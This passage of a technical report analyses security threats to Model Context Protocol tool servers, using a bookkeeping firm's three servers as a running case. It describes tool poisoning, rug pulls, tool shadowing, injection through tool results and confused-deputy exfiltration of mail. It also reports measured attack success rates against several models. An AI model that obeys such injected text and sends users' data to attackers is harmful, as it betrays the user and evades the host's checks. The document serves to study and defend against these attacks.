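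According to Dhamsania, drawing on a comparison of the NSA guidance with OWASP's list, only two of the ten risks lie in text that an agent reads and acts on, and the other eight concern infrastructure such as credentials and identity. That count suggests prompt injection gets too much attention relative to the other risks, but it doesn't measure how much damage each risk can do. The converter's attack also fits no single entry well, because the vendor stored the token properly and its scope never grew, yet the attacker could use it.

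Of these documents, *MCP-38* by Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) describes its method most systematically. They divided MCP into the user's interaction with the agent, the client, the protocol and the server. For each part, they asked what an adversary could "control, inject, forge, or exhaust", and how this would affect the model's decisions or the system's integrity. They compared the candidate threats with existing frameworks and academic work, and kept those for which they found evidence of a successful attack in a laboratory or in actual use. This left 38 threats, which they grouped by the kind of countermeasure needed.

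Filtering by evidence keeps speculation out, but it also excludes attacks that nobody has yet demonstrated, some of which may matter to a defender, especially after a new revision of the protocol. Grouping by countermeasure helps an engineer divide a budget. Shen and colleagues put rug pulls in a category on identity and supply chains, where they recommend cryptographic controls such as signed tool definitions. A signature would reveal that someone other than the vendor had changed a definition, but not that the converter now does something different with an invoice after receiving it.

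Documents like these also go out of date quickly. CoSAI describes every connection as a stateful session, which was correct before the protocol's July 2026 revision. Now, a server that needs to remember something between calls issues a handle (a string such as a workflow number), and the client sends it back with later calls. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reported that Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, thinks the revision removed some risks in the protocol but left more of the security work to developers and operators.

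Kale goes further and treats a stolen handle as a valid credential. This is true only of servers that break the maintainers' rule against accepting possession of a handle as proof of identity. A careful server ties each handle to the logged-in user and rejects it from anyone else. This stops a stranger who has copied the handle, but it doesn't stop injected text from causing the user's own assistant to send it, because that request comes from the right user. Whether the handle is safe therefore depends on which adversary the server's developer had in mind.

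### Five adversaries in the firm's case

The firm's three servers give five adversaries different starting points. In the table, "through the model" means the attack works only if text misleads the model and the host allows the resulting calls.

| Adversary | Can read | Can write | Can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converter, malicious from the start | Invoices sent to it, and the ledger if its token allows; mail and repositories through the model | Ledger entries; mail and repositories through the model | Money, if the firm pays false invoices; model usage |
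| Converter, honest but later compromised | The same, plus whatever the vendor has stored since registration | The same | The same |
| Mail server, honest but relaying a hostile message | Nothing directly; mail and repositories through the model | Text in the model's context; ledger entries, mail and repositories through the model | Money and model usage, both through the model |
| Converter, honest but vulnerable | Depends on the flaw; perhaps the firm's invoices | Ledger entries, if the flaw gives access to the token | Money, if the firm pays false invoices |
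| Malicious authorization server | Mail or repositories, if it obtains a login code or token for them | Whatever that token permits | Paid usage of that service, if the token permits it |

A converter that was malicious from the start and one that an attacker took over later can do nearly the same things, but the firm would stop them by different means. Careful vetting at registration might expose a fraudulent vendor, but it can't expose a break-in three months later. The firm needs a narrow accounting token that it can revoke quickly and a way to notice odd ledger entries to protect itself against a later break-in. A malicious vendor also has an initial advantage because it can choose which permissions to request.

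The hostile message requires the least of the attacker. Anyone who knows the firm's email address can send one, without controlling a server or holding any credential. The mail server is working correctly when it delivers the message, so checks on its identity or code find nothing wrong. CoSAI cites a demonstration involving Supabase, a database service. Researchers showed that text in a support ticket could lead an AI coding tool to expose private tables through a connected server with direct access to the database.

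A vulnerable server may harm the firm without any attacker. CoSAI also describes a case from May 2025 in which a flaw at the work-management company Asana let data cross between customer organisations, affecting up to 1,000 enterprises. Rules about what the model may do would have little effect on such a fault, because it lies in how the server stores and separates data. The user depends on the operator to find and repair it.

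A hostile converter can direct the client to a malicious authorization server, because each tool server tells the client where to log in. The attacker then tries to make the client send them a login code or token that an honest authorization server issued for the mail or code-hosting server. The July revision's check on replies addresses this if the honest authorization server identifies itself in its replies.

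The taxonomies don't supply the incident data needed to rank the five by likelihood. For the bookkeeper, it seems sensible to start with the hostile message, because that attack takes the least effort, and the compromised converter, because registration doesn't protect against it.

### In what sense the threat model is missing

Researchers have studied attacks on tool servers at length. CoSAI and MCP-38 alone list more than 70 threats between them, with considerable overlap. But researchers have not agreed on which adversaries a host must withstand and what must remain safe when one succeeds.

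Browser makers have such an agreement. They assume that any page may be hostile, so if one site can read another site's login cookies, they treat it as a browser bug and fix it. Makers of AI hosts share no equivalent commitment. Suppose the converter's tool definition leads the assistant to send the firm's mail to the attacker. The SDK has worked as designed, and the mail server has answered a request that carried a valid token. The host may also have followed every binding rule, since most clients treat an installed server as trusted. It's therefore unclear which of these companies has a bug to fix.

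Hosts can share a minimum threat model, including the assumption that any registered server may turn hostile, and have each maker publish where its product falls short. There is good reason to leave the details to each product, because the risks differ between deployments. A programmer who runs an agent in an isolated test environment has less to lose than a bookkeeper with access to the ledger, and CoSAI is right to separate the deployments.

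Turning that assumption into rules is harder than extending the lists of attacks. A rule that text from one server must not influence calls to another would break the firm's task, because the assistant has to read an invoice in the mail and pass it to the converter. Host makers would have to agree on which of these flows to allow, with what data, and when to involve the user.

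## Knowing which server was approved and whether it has changed

A rule about what the assistant may pass from the mail server to the converter works only if the host can recognise both servers. By the fourth month, recognising the converter has become difficult because the attacker's converter still has the name, web address and tool description that the bookkeeper approved.

### What an approval refers to

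According to Shen and colleagues, MCP doesn't require servers to prove their identity cryptographically, so trust rests on a web address or a local file path. The bookkeeper probably meant to approve a particular vendor whose tool does a particular job. An approval could refer to a name, a publisher, a web address, a version of the code, a set of tool definitions or the server's behaviour. Each of these can change while others stay the same.

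| Change | What can stay the same | Check that may catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner sells a package, and the buyer releases a hostile version | Name and tool definitions | Version pin |
| A vendor lets its domain expire, and a stranger registers it | Web address | Signed definitions, if the stranger alters them |
| An attacker steals a maintainer's account and publishes an update | Name and publisher | Version pin |
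| The vendor edits a tool's description | Name, publisher and web address | Hash of the tool definitions |
| The vendor changes the code behind a remote tool | Name, publisher, web address and tool definitions | Test calls, in some cases |

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured some of these changes in the MCP Registry, the protocol's official public list of servers. In August 2026 the Registry listed 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. About half of those 8,900 had changed their description, packages or web address between versions, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, but neither the Registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

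### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025 researchers identified `postmark-mcp` as the first malicious tool server found in actual use. Postmark, which sends email for other companies' software, kept the code of its own tool server on GitHub. An independent developer copied that code and published it under the same name on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Postmark was not involved and had not previously published its server there.

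The first 15 versions worked as users expected. According to the security company Koi, which gave the fullest account, version 1.0.16 added one line of code, line 231, that put the developer's own address in the blind-copy field of every email the server sent. Koi's automated monitoring flagged the new version for a change in behaviour, and its researchers then found the line.

The attack exposed any email users sent through the server, which could include password resets, invoices and internal memos. The assistant had no sign of the attack because the server added the extra recipient after receiving the call, then reported that the email was sent. Even a user who checked every argument before approving a call would have seen only the intended recipient.

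Version 1.0.16 came out on 17 September, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. Koi published its report eight days later, according to the date in Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. OSV, a public database of open-source security problems, listed the package the next day as *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). When Koi contacted the developer, he didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. That stopped new installations, but servers already installed kept sending blind copies of emails. Koi and Postmark told users to remove the package, search their email logs and replace any credentials they had sent by email.

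The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. It counted 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and assumed that each of the resulting 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT put total downloads at just over 1,643, barely more than Koi's figure for one week. Koi sells a product that detects such packages, and it acknowledges that its estimate is a guess.

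Checking the publisher would have given users grounds for suspicion from version 1.0.0, because the package used Postmark's name but did not come from Postmark. Testing the tool would have revealed nothing suspicious until version 1.0.16.

### Pinning a version

Version pinning, the simplest remedy, would have protected most of these users. It makes the host start one exact release of a package instead of the latest. Users who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have kept running the clean code, but anyone who first installed the server on 18 September and pinned the current version would have pinned the malicious one.

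Pinning a server to a version number assumes that the number always leads to the same file. To check this, the client can also store a hash of the package, a short value computed from the file's contents. Any change to the file changes the hash, so the client can refuse a file that doesn't match. The packages the server depends on need to be pinned and hashed too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers and found three whose error messages changed after a reinstall at the same version numbers. The servers' development kit accepted a wide range of versions of another library, and the reinstall had fetched a newer version of that library.

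Pinning protects against a sold package or a stolen maintainer account only until the next update. It also delays security fixes, so someone has to review new releases and decide when to update. A remote server gives the user no package to pin. Kraishan recommends that clients remember the server's host name from first use and alert the user if it changes. That would catch a redirected address but not the attack on the converter, whose address stayed the same.

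### Comparing tool definitions by hash

A client can also hash the tool definitions, which it receives from local and remote servers alike. For the converter this would work as follows:

1. On the day of registration, the host puts the definition of `convert_invoice` into a standard form, with the fields in alphabetical order and no optional spaces.
2. It computes a hash of that text and stores it with the bookkeeper's approval.
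3. Whenever the client fetches the tool list again, the host repeats the computation and compares the two values.
4. If they differ, the host withholds the tool from the model, shows the bookkeeper what changed and asks again.

In standard form, the converter's original definition is a single line:

```json
{"description":"Read an invoice and post it to the ledger","inputSchema":{"properties":{"invoice_text":{"type":"string"}},"required":["invoice_text"],"type":"object"},"name":"convert_invoice"}
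```

If the attacker adds a second input called `mail_thread`, supposedly to help match invoices to orders, the model might start sending the firm's correspondence along with each invoice. The table compares this change with two others. Its hashes are invented and shortened; SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters.

| What the converter does in month four | Stored hash | New hash | Response of the host |
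|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the same fields in a different order | `7c1e…a4` | `7c1e…a4` | Keeps offering the tool |
| Adds `mail_thread` to the inputs | `7c1e…a4` | `e95b…02` | Withholds the tool and asks |
| Keeps the definition but posts false entries | `7c1e…a4` | `7c1e…a4` | Keeps offering the tool |

Putting server descriptions in a standard form before hashing them prevents false alarms. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a system that removed surrounding spaces before hashing. A later check that skipped this step wrongly reported 34 of 781 descriptions as changed.

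The choice of fields to hash also matters. A code comparison by the security company Socket shows that the AI SDK, a programming library from Vercel, has a function that hashes each tool's title, description and input format. The application's developer has to store the original values and respond to a mismatch. The function's documentation doesn't list annotations among the hashed fields. A host that skips confirmation for tools marked `readOnlyHint: true` should hash annotations too, because otherwise a server could add that hint after approval without changing the hash.

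Vercel also offers developers a stricter option, a program that copies the tool definitions into the application's own source code. The vendor's later edits to the definitions then reach the model only if the developer imports them. But as Vercel notes, calls still go to the live server, so this protects against changed descriptions but not changed code. Neither method covers the text of a tool's results, which differs from call to call.

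### Signing the definitions

A stored hash shows whether a tool definition has changed since the hash was stored, but not who wrote the definition. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) proposed in *ETDI* that providers sign their tool definitions. The provider signs with a private key, and clients verify the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures. The signature covers the name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions.

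When the client receives a tool definition, it checks the signature and rejects the tool if the check fails. It then looks up the version the user last approved. If the new version number is higher, the client asks the user to approve it. If the number is the same but the hash differs, the client records possible tampering and also asks the user. If the version is older, the client follows its operator's policy. After approval, it stores the new version number and hash.

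This would stop a stranger who registers the vendor's expired domain from introducing new definitions, because the stranger lacks the key. It would also expose an impostor claiming to be Postmark, provided the client got Postmark's real public key from a reliable source. But the developer of `postmark-mcp` could easily have signed his package under his own name, both before and after adding the malicious line.

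Bhatt and colleagues illustrate rug pulls with an invented tool called "Daily Wallpaper", whose provider later makes it search the user's documents while still calling it version 1.0. They require a new signed version for any change in functionality. They also suggest including a hash of the technical description of the tool's backend, so that changes there become visible. An honest provider would follow the rule, but the one in the example is trying to avoid a new approval and could leave the definition, the backend's description and the signature unchanged.

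Signatures on packages have a similar weakness. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a registry's signature proves only that a file matches what someone uploaded. An attacker who uploads a release with a stolen token gets the same signature as the real maintainer. A provenance attestation, a signed statement of where a file came from, can also identify the source repository, the exact revision and the process that built the package. A client that requires the usual build process could then reject a release built on an attacker's laptop, but not one from an attacker who controls that process.

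### What the MCP Registry checks

The MCP Registry checks who may publish under a name. The notes page *Model Context Protocol Registry* explains that a publisher who logs in through GitHub gets names that begin with `io.github` and the account name. A company can instead use its own domain after proving that it controls it. For packages, the publisher of the listing must also prove control of the package, and the method depends on the package type, according to the Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*.

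These rules would have prevented the developer of `postmark-mcp` from listing his server under Postmark's domain. But the Registry had opened only nine days before the malicious release, and anyone could install the package directly from npm. If a publisher sells its domain, lets it expire or loses control of its GitHub account, the new holder can also pass the check.

The Registry doesn't examine what a server does before listing it. The Model Context Protocol post launching the Registry invited the community to report malicious servers, which maintainers can then remove. Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of the Registry's 72,606 version records, so nobody can use it to check whether a tool's description has changed. Kraishan proposes that the Registry record these definitions, and that clients ask users for approval again when a server moves to a new host.

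In July 2026 the project's documentation still described the Registry as a preview, subject to breaking changes and data resets. In late November 2026 the charter of the Model Context Protocol Security Interest Group still listed server identity and signed assertions as subjects for which the group was to develop requirements. MCP thus has no agreed way for a server to prove that it is the one a user approved.

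### Attested admission

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a detailed design for such a proof. The design began as part of Enclawed, an agent product from Metere's company, which needed to use Google's mail and calendar servers without exposing every tool they offer. It leaves MCP's messages unchanged and adds a check in the host.

A server publishes a clearance assertion, a small signed file at a fixed location on its website. The file names the server, its publisher and the most sensitive class of data it may handle. The host has a trust root, a list of public keys it accepts, each with the levels that its holder may vouch for. The list is pinned, meaning that the host locks it at startup so that nothing can add a key while the agent runs. Before using the server, the host checks that:

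- the file is a valid, signed assertion for a tool server;
- the signing key is in the trust root, has not expired and may vouch for the stated level;
- the signature matches the file;
- the level is high enough for the data involved;
- the server's host name is on the assertion's list, if it has one.

Even after admitting a server, the host allows only the tools on a separate list for that server, whatever the server advertises. If the firm had put only `convert_invoice` on the converter's list, an attacker who added a `delete_entry` tool could not get the assistant to call it. When a server fails its check, the host blocks the connection in strict enforcement mode, while in permissive mode it warns and records the failure but may continue. In both modes, the host logs its decisions in a way that makes later tampering with the log detectable.

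All 48 of Metere's tests passed. In them, the host rejected all 31 disguised or altered tool names and all 12 invalid assertions. Metere then used the language model Llama 3.2 to generate attacks. The host rejected all 27,025 distinct tool names and all 14,378 forged assertions without sending anything over the network.

These large numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the host accepts only exact matches for tool names and the model had no private key to forge signatures with, so any correct program would have rejected everything. The smaller hand-built set was more informative because it exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which failed to check that an assertion came from the right host. None of the tests measured what a server does once the host has admitted it. Metere's company makes the product.

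Metere explicitly excludes that last question and changes after admission, which covers the converter's case. The host's checks don't require the server to hold a secret key of its own, since the vendor signs the assertion in advance and anyone can download it. An attacker who takes over the converter can therefore leave the file in place and pass every check until the signing key expires. A stranger who saved a copy and later registered the vendor's expired domain could also pass every check until then. The design has no quick way to revoke an assertion, and Metere leaves that to future work.

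Public servers such as Google's don't publish these assertions yet, so Enclawed relies on a signed server description that ships with the host. The list of permitted tools works without the server operator's cooperation, so other hosts could adopt it without waiting for a standard. It would probably be the most useful part of the design for the firm.

### Changed behaviour behind an unchanged definition

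Every check so far covers a name, a key, a file or a piece of text, and the operator of a remote server can change what it does without altering any of them. These checks can therefore prove a server's identity and that nobody has altered its definitions, but not that the server behaves well.

A host can detect some changes by testing a tool's behaviour directly. Chen and colleagues record a tool's answers to a set of test inputs at the time of approval, then later send a secret selection of the same inputs and compare the answers. They tested this on 16 tasks, with some of the agent's tools swapped for altered copies. The agent received wrong values in 15 tasks without the check and in 9 with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test inputs never triggered the altered behaviour. The agent completed every task with and without the check, so task success alone would not have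 exposed the problem.

In the same study, 7 of the 59 tools gave different answers within eleven weeks although their version pins had not changed. None of the changes was evidence of malice. Three of the seven tools were weather tools whose content had been legitimately updated, and three were the tools affected by the reinstall. A host that treated every difference as an attack would have raised seven false alarms.

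Testing works poorly for the converter because each test of `convert_invoice` posts an entry to the ledger. The firm would need a separate test account, which an attacker could recognise and behave well in. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't detect a tool that copies data elsewhere while returning the usual answer, as `postmark-mcp` did. Test calls also wouldn't reveal an attacker using the accounting token directly. A gateway can continuously monitor definitions and answers for changes, but only in the traffic that passes through it.

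### What the checks cost

Legitimate servers change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and later releases of MCP servers and found that 54.6% of the original tools had been modified or withdrawn by the latest version. A host that asked the user about each change would add to approval fatigue.

The burden depends on the number of servers. Bharti followed the official Registry for 89 days and estimated that about 19% of entries changed in that time. If the firm's three servers were typical and changed independently, the chance of at least one change in three months would be about 47%. A bookkeeper can manage changes at that rate. A company with 100 servers could expect about 19 to change. These figures are only rough because Registry entries don't include tool definitions. Bharti also found that the most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes, so a few servers would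 cause most of the prompts.

Hosts could ask users only about changes that matter, such as a new input, a new tool or a move to another host, and show the old and new text side by side. Rewording is harder to sort automatically, because a single sentence in a description can alter how the model uses a tool. Even a change that seems harmless is some reason to look at the server again. Kraishan found that servers with unannounced changes had about three times the odds of a serious scanner finding, probably because both reflect careless maintenance.

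Signatures require key management. A vendor has to keep its private key off the server that an attacker might break into, replace it from time to time, and get the new public key to every client. If the vendor loses the key, its next legitimate update looks like an attack. If someone steals the key, clients need prompt notice to stop accepting it.

Someone also has to decide which keys belong in the trust root, and Metere leaves this to each deployment. Linux distributions offer a precedent. Nesbitt describes how Debian accepts source code only from vetted packagers, builds the programs on its own machines and signs the result. This takes ongoing work by people who know the software, and it is hard to apply to remote servers because their code stays with the operator. A large company could maintain its own list of keys. A small firm would probably accept whatever list came with its assistant,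 so the assistant's maker would decide which vendors the firm could use.

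## How one server can influence the use of the others

Even if the assistant could confirm at every connection that it had reached the same converter the bookkeeper approved, the firm's mail would still be at risk, because the converter can affect it without contacting the mail server. Its operator only has to add text to the context of the model that calls the mail tools.

### Separate connections, one context

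Each server has its own client, but the definitions from all three servers, the bookkeeper's request and every tool result end up in one context. The model reads that context as a single sequence when it chooses its next call.

Hosts usually label which text came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight. But nothing enforces these labels the way an operating system blocks a program from reading another program's memory. Only training keeps a model from following an instruction that the converter's vendor wrote. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), an analysis of MCP's first specification, therefore lists the lack of isolation between servers as a design weakness. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds that MCP has no fine-grained way to restrict what a tool may do once a task is under way.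 A model that can use a mail tool to find invoices can also use it for whatever else a stranger's text suggests.

This weakness exists wherever a model with tools reads untrusted text, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*. MCP did not create the weakness, but it makes combining tools from companies that have no dealings with one another much easier.

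### Four ways to influence the assistant

Tool poisoning places an instruction in a tool definition. The model reads definitions before it calls any tool, so the instruction can take effect even if the poisoned tool is never called. For example, the converter's description might contain an instruction to mention the vendor's name whenever the assistant reports a total. The bookkeeper would then see the name in an answer about travel expenses that didn't involve the converter. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a definition that has no visible effect until the user types a common phrase such as "thank you", when the model forwards the conversation so far to the attacker. A short trial of the server might not reveal such an instruction.

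A poisoned definition can also change how the model uses another server's tool. Suppose the converter's description includes an instruction to begin the subject line of every email about an invoice with "INV". The mail server's definition stays the same, and the request it receives is well-formed. The bookkeeper might even like the result. But the converter's vendor has set a parameter of someone else's tool, and it could have changed the recipient instead of the subject line.

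Colliding names cause a simpler problem. If the mail server and the converter both offer a tool called `search`, a request for a supplier's letter could go to the converter and return a list of currencies. A host can prevent this by putting the server's name in front of each tool's name, but that doesn't stop one server's description from influencing how the model uses another's tool. Sources use the term "tool shadowing" differently. *MCPGuard* (2025) connects it with weaknesses in MCP's naming and context management, while the writer Elena Cross, whom Willison quotes, uses it for any server that overrides or intercepts calls to a trusted one.

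Injection through results doesn't require a hostile server. For example, a supplier might include an instruction in their email signature for any AI assistant to answer in rhyme. The mail server delivers the message unchanged, and the assistant follows the instruction in its next answer.

### From the converter to the mail server

In the fourth month, the attacker who controls the converter leaves the definition of `convert_invoice` alone, so a hash check finds nothing. The attack on the mail could then run as follows:

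1. The assistant sends an invoice to the converter. The converter posts it and returns the usual confirmation, with an added passage about forwarding supplier correspondence to an outside address.
2. The host appends the result to the context, which already contains the mail tools' definitions.
3. If the passage misleads the model, it outputs a call to the mail server's sending tool with that address as the recipient.
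4. The host passes the call to the mail server's client, which attaches the bookkeeper's token.
5. The mail server finds a valid token with the correct audience and a scope that includes sending, and it sends the message.

The attacker never sees the mail token. The assistant acts as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The mail server has no reason to reject the request, which comes from the right client on behalf of the right user, and it logs the message as an ordinary email.

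Taking away the assistant's permission to send mail would block step 5, but the attacker could still get the messages if the converter's text led the model to copy them into the `invoice_text` field of its next call to the converter. This requires only permission to read mail, which the assistant needs to find the invoices.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated such an attack in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025). It connected the code editor Cursor to two servers, an honest one for the messaging service WhatsApp and a hostile one that offered a daily fact. The hostile server first presented a harmless tool definition for the user to approve. On its second launch, it replaced this with a definition that changed how the model used WhatsApp's sending tool, a switch known as a rug pull. When the user next asked the model to send a message, it sent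 the message to the attacker's number with the chat history attached.

The assistant never called the hostile tool. The data left through WhatsApp itself, so running the hostile server in a sandbox would have made no difference. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, since the assistant had legitimate access to the messages.

Cursor asked the user to confirm the call. The prompt showed a raw phone number, which few people would recognise as wrong, and a message that looked like a short greeting. The stolen text was out of view far to the right, and Cursor hid the scrollbar that would have hinted at it. A host could easily have shown the whole message, and Willison urged developers to stop hiding scrollbars.

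Two days later Invariant Labs added an experiment without a hostile server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message, and the model leaked the user's contacts after reading it in a list of chats. This attack took more work because the researchers had to adapt the text to the format of the tool's result. They suggested that models may treat tool results as less authoritative than tool definitions. Invariant Labs did not report a success rate or name the model for either experiment, so the experiments show that the attacks were possible in early 2025 but not how often they worked.

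### How often models followed poisoned definitions

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often such attacks worked. They collected 353 tools from 45 real servers and wrote 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool. They put the poisoned definition into the model's context next to the legitimate ones and recorded which call the model produced. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a legitimate tool for the harmful action.

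The attacks succeeded in an average of 36.5% of valid responses across 20 model settings. The success rate was highest against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, and close to the average against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 34.3%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Wang and colleagues compared three attack designs. Changing a parameter of a call that the user wanted succeeded most often, in 46.7% of cases. A poisoned tool that posed as a useful function and redirected the model to another tool succeeded in 36.7% of cases, and one that posed as a background check in 26.7%. For the firm, the altered parameter is also the hardest to notice, because the assistant sends the email the bookkeeper asked for and only the recipient is wrong.

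Models that resisted the attacks mostly ignored the poisoned text. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases, so a user would rarely have received a warning that a server was hostile. In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues didn't count these calls as successful attacks because they aren't stealthy, but a user would be unlikely to consider them safe.

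The researchers also took attack texts that an older benchmark had placed in tool results and put them in tool definitions. In the two model settings they tried, these attacks succeeded at most 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% and 14% for attacks written for definitions. A model that passes a test of one kind of injection may therefore still fail a test of the other.

The benchmark ends when the model proposes a call. In practice, a host might block the call or ask the user first, so the rates measure what models attempted rather than how often data would have been lost.

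### What the host adds

In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues connected seven complete applications, including Claude Desktop, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI, to a server with four poisoned tools (*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, 2026). The tools were designed to make the assistant read secret files, log the use of other tools, create a deceptive link and run a script from the internet.

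Huang and colleagues ran four tests on each of seven applications and rated 16 of the 28 combinations safe, 7 partly safe and 5 unsafe. Cursor was unsafe in all four tests. The logging tool is the most relevant to the firm because it was presented as having priority over every other server's tools. In Cursor, the model followed that priority and called the logging tool before the others. This created a file listing the tools the model used and the user's requests. Four of the seven applications blocked this attack.

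Some of these ratings need qualification. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because a text terminal displayed no clickable link. Cursor and the Visual Studio Code extension Cline received unsafe ratings in the script test because they ran the script when the user explicitly asked, not because a tool definition misled them. Most applications used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Cursor chose among several models by default, so the model as well as the host may have contributed to its poor result.

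Much of the protection came from the model. Five of the seven applications did not scan tool definitions, and the other two did so only in part. In Claude Desktop, one of the five, the model itself refused to read the secret files. A scan is fairly easy to add. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools*, report that theirs caught all 20 poisoned definitions they had planted and raised no false alarms on 42 real tools. However, they chose both the attacks and the rules for finding them, and they acknowledge that a plainly worded instruction could get through.

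### Attacks assembled from honest servers

Zhao and colleagues examined an attack that doesn't require control of any server. The attacker publishes text on a web page or sends it in a message. When an assistant reads the text during an ordinary task, it leads the model to collect private data with one tool and send it out with another.

The researchers surveyed 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers for abilities that such an attack could use. A language model classified the tools from their descriptions, three reviewers checked the results, and the researchers then ran the suspicious tools in a real host. They confirmed that 1,062 tools on 370 servers could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. This is probably an undercount, because about 30% of the servers required accounts that the team couldn't easily get.

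They then built ten chains of three tools each and tried each chain ten times in Cursor with automatic approval. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. Results ranged from eight successes in ten for a chain of web, file and mail tools to none for a chain that ended in a tool for naming music collections. The attack worked better when the tools plausibly belonged to one task. The firm's mail, invoice and ledger tools do, so the attack is more likely to work there.

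### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out. The firm's servers provide these three abilities as follows.

| Server | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 20,000 messages | Any message from a stranger | Sending an email |
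| Code hosting | Private repositories | Comments from outsiders | Posting in a public repository |
| Invoice converter | What it reports from the ledger | Its definitions and results | The text of each invoice sent to it |

The mail server provides all three by itself, so removing the converter would not make the session safe. One of the chains that Zhao and colleagues tested used tools from a single Microsoft 365 server and leaked old emails in three of ten attempts. The GitHub server's leak of private repositories also needed only one server.

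However, only two of the 1,360 servers in the survey had confirmed tools for all three abilities. Reviewing each server separately would rarely reveal this combination, yet users can easily create it by connecting two or three ordinary servers. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers therefore call risk "a property of the session, not of any single server". They cite a case in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. The calendar server was not at fault, and the event could have done much less without the code tool.

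Approving servers individually misses the risks that come from combining them. Suppose the bookkeeper approved the mail server when the assistant could only read and summarise messages. Once the converter is added, the mail's contents could leave through it, although nothing about the mail server or its token has changed. The host would have to review the earlier approval every time someone adds a server.

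Willison recommends removing at least one of the three abilities, and the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to restrict. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, introduced in June 2026, limits ChatGPT's outgoing network requests but doesn't stop the model from reading hostile text. However, it is difficult to find every route by which data can leave. In July 2026, Willison described an attack on Claude's web-reading tool, which could open only addresses that came from the user, from search results or from pages it had already read. The researcher Ayush Paul used links on a web page to extract a user's name, home city and employer through the sequence of pages Claude visited. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links found on the pages it fetched.

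The trifecta covers only data theft. Hostile text could also lead the assistant to post a false invoice to the ledger without any private data leaving the firm. This attack requires only untrusted content and a tool that can make changes.

### Whether better-trained models solve the problem

Most of the high attack success rates come from old models, and newer ones resist the attacks much better. Zhao and colleagues ran one of their chains with different models in five hosts, trying three versions of the attack text five times each. The table combines their results with those of other tests.

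| Test | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, poisoned definitions | o1-mini | 72.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, hostile web page | DeepSeek-R1 | 45 of 60 |
| Same test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 |
| Same test | GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 |
| Same test | GPT-5 | 0 of 75 |
| Same test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 75 |
| Trajectory Labs, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0 of 720 |

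Anthropic commissioned the last test, which Willison quotes. The evaluators used 72 scenarios that they had withheld from the company. Anthropic's coding agent ran in auto mode, so an automated permission check helped the models. In June 2026, Anthropic had also reported that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. *MCPTox*'s average of 36.5% clearly doesn't apply to these models.

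Developers' training of models to resist injection is a likelier explanation for the improvement than greater capability alone, though none of these studies isolates its effect. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to mislead because they followed instructions better. Turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8B, a small model, raised the attacks' success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%.

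A score of zero on a fixed set of attacks doesn't mean that no attack works. An attacker can keep looking for one that the evaluators didn't try, and needs to find only one. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August 2026 that his attacks on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode had worked in three or four of five runs.

Even a low success rate matters if an attacker can try often. If the 720 attempts had been independent, a true success rate of 0.4% would still have produced no successes about one time in twenty. At that rate, an attacker who sent 500 hostile messages would have about an 87% chance that at least one worked. The real risk could be much lower, or higher for attacks unlike those in the test. The 720 attempts were repeated runs of 72 scenarios, so they provide less information than 720 different attacks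 would.

The host also affects how often a model leaks data. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4.1 leaked data in 9 of 15 attempts in OpenAI's Codex but in 3 of 60 across the other four hosts. A firm whose assistant switches to a cheaper model for routine invoices may lose protection without noticing. There is also little direct evidence from late 2026 on poisoned definitions. Alfred and Bob cite a comparison of agent frameworks in which 22.9% of attacks succeeded without the frameworks' own defences, but this figure is second-hand and is weak evidence about the best models.

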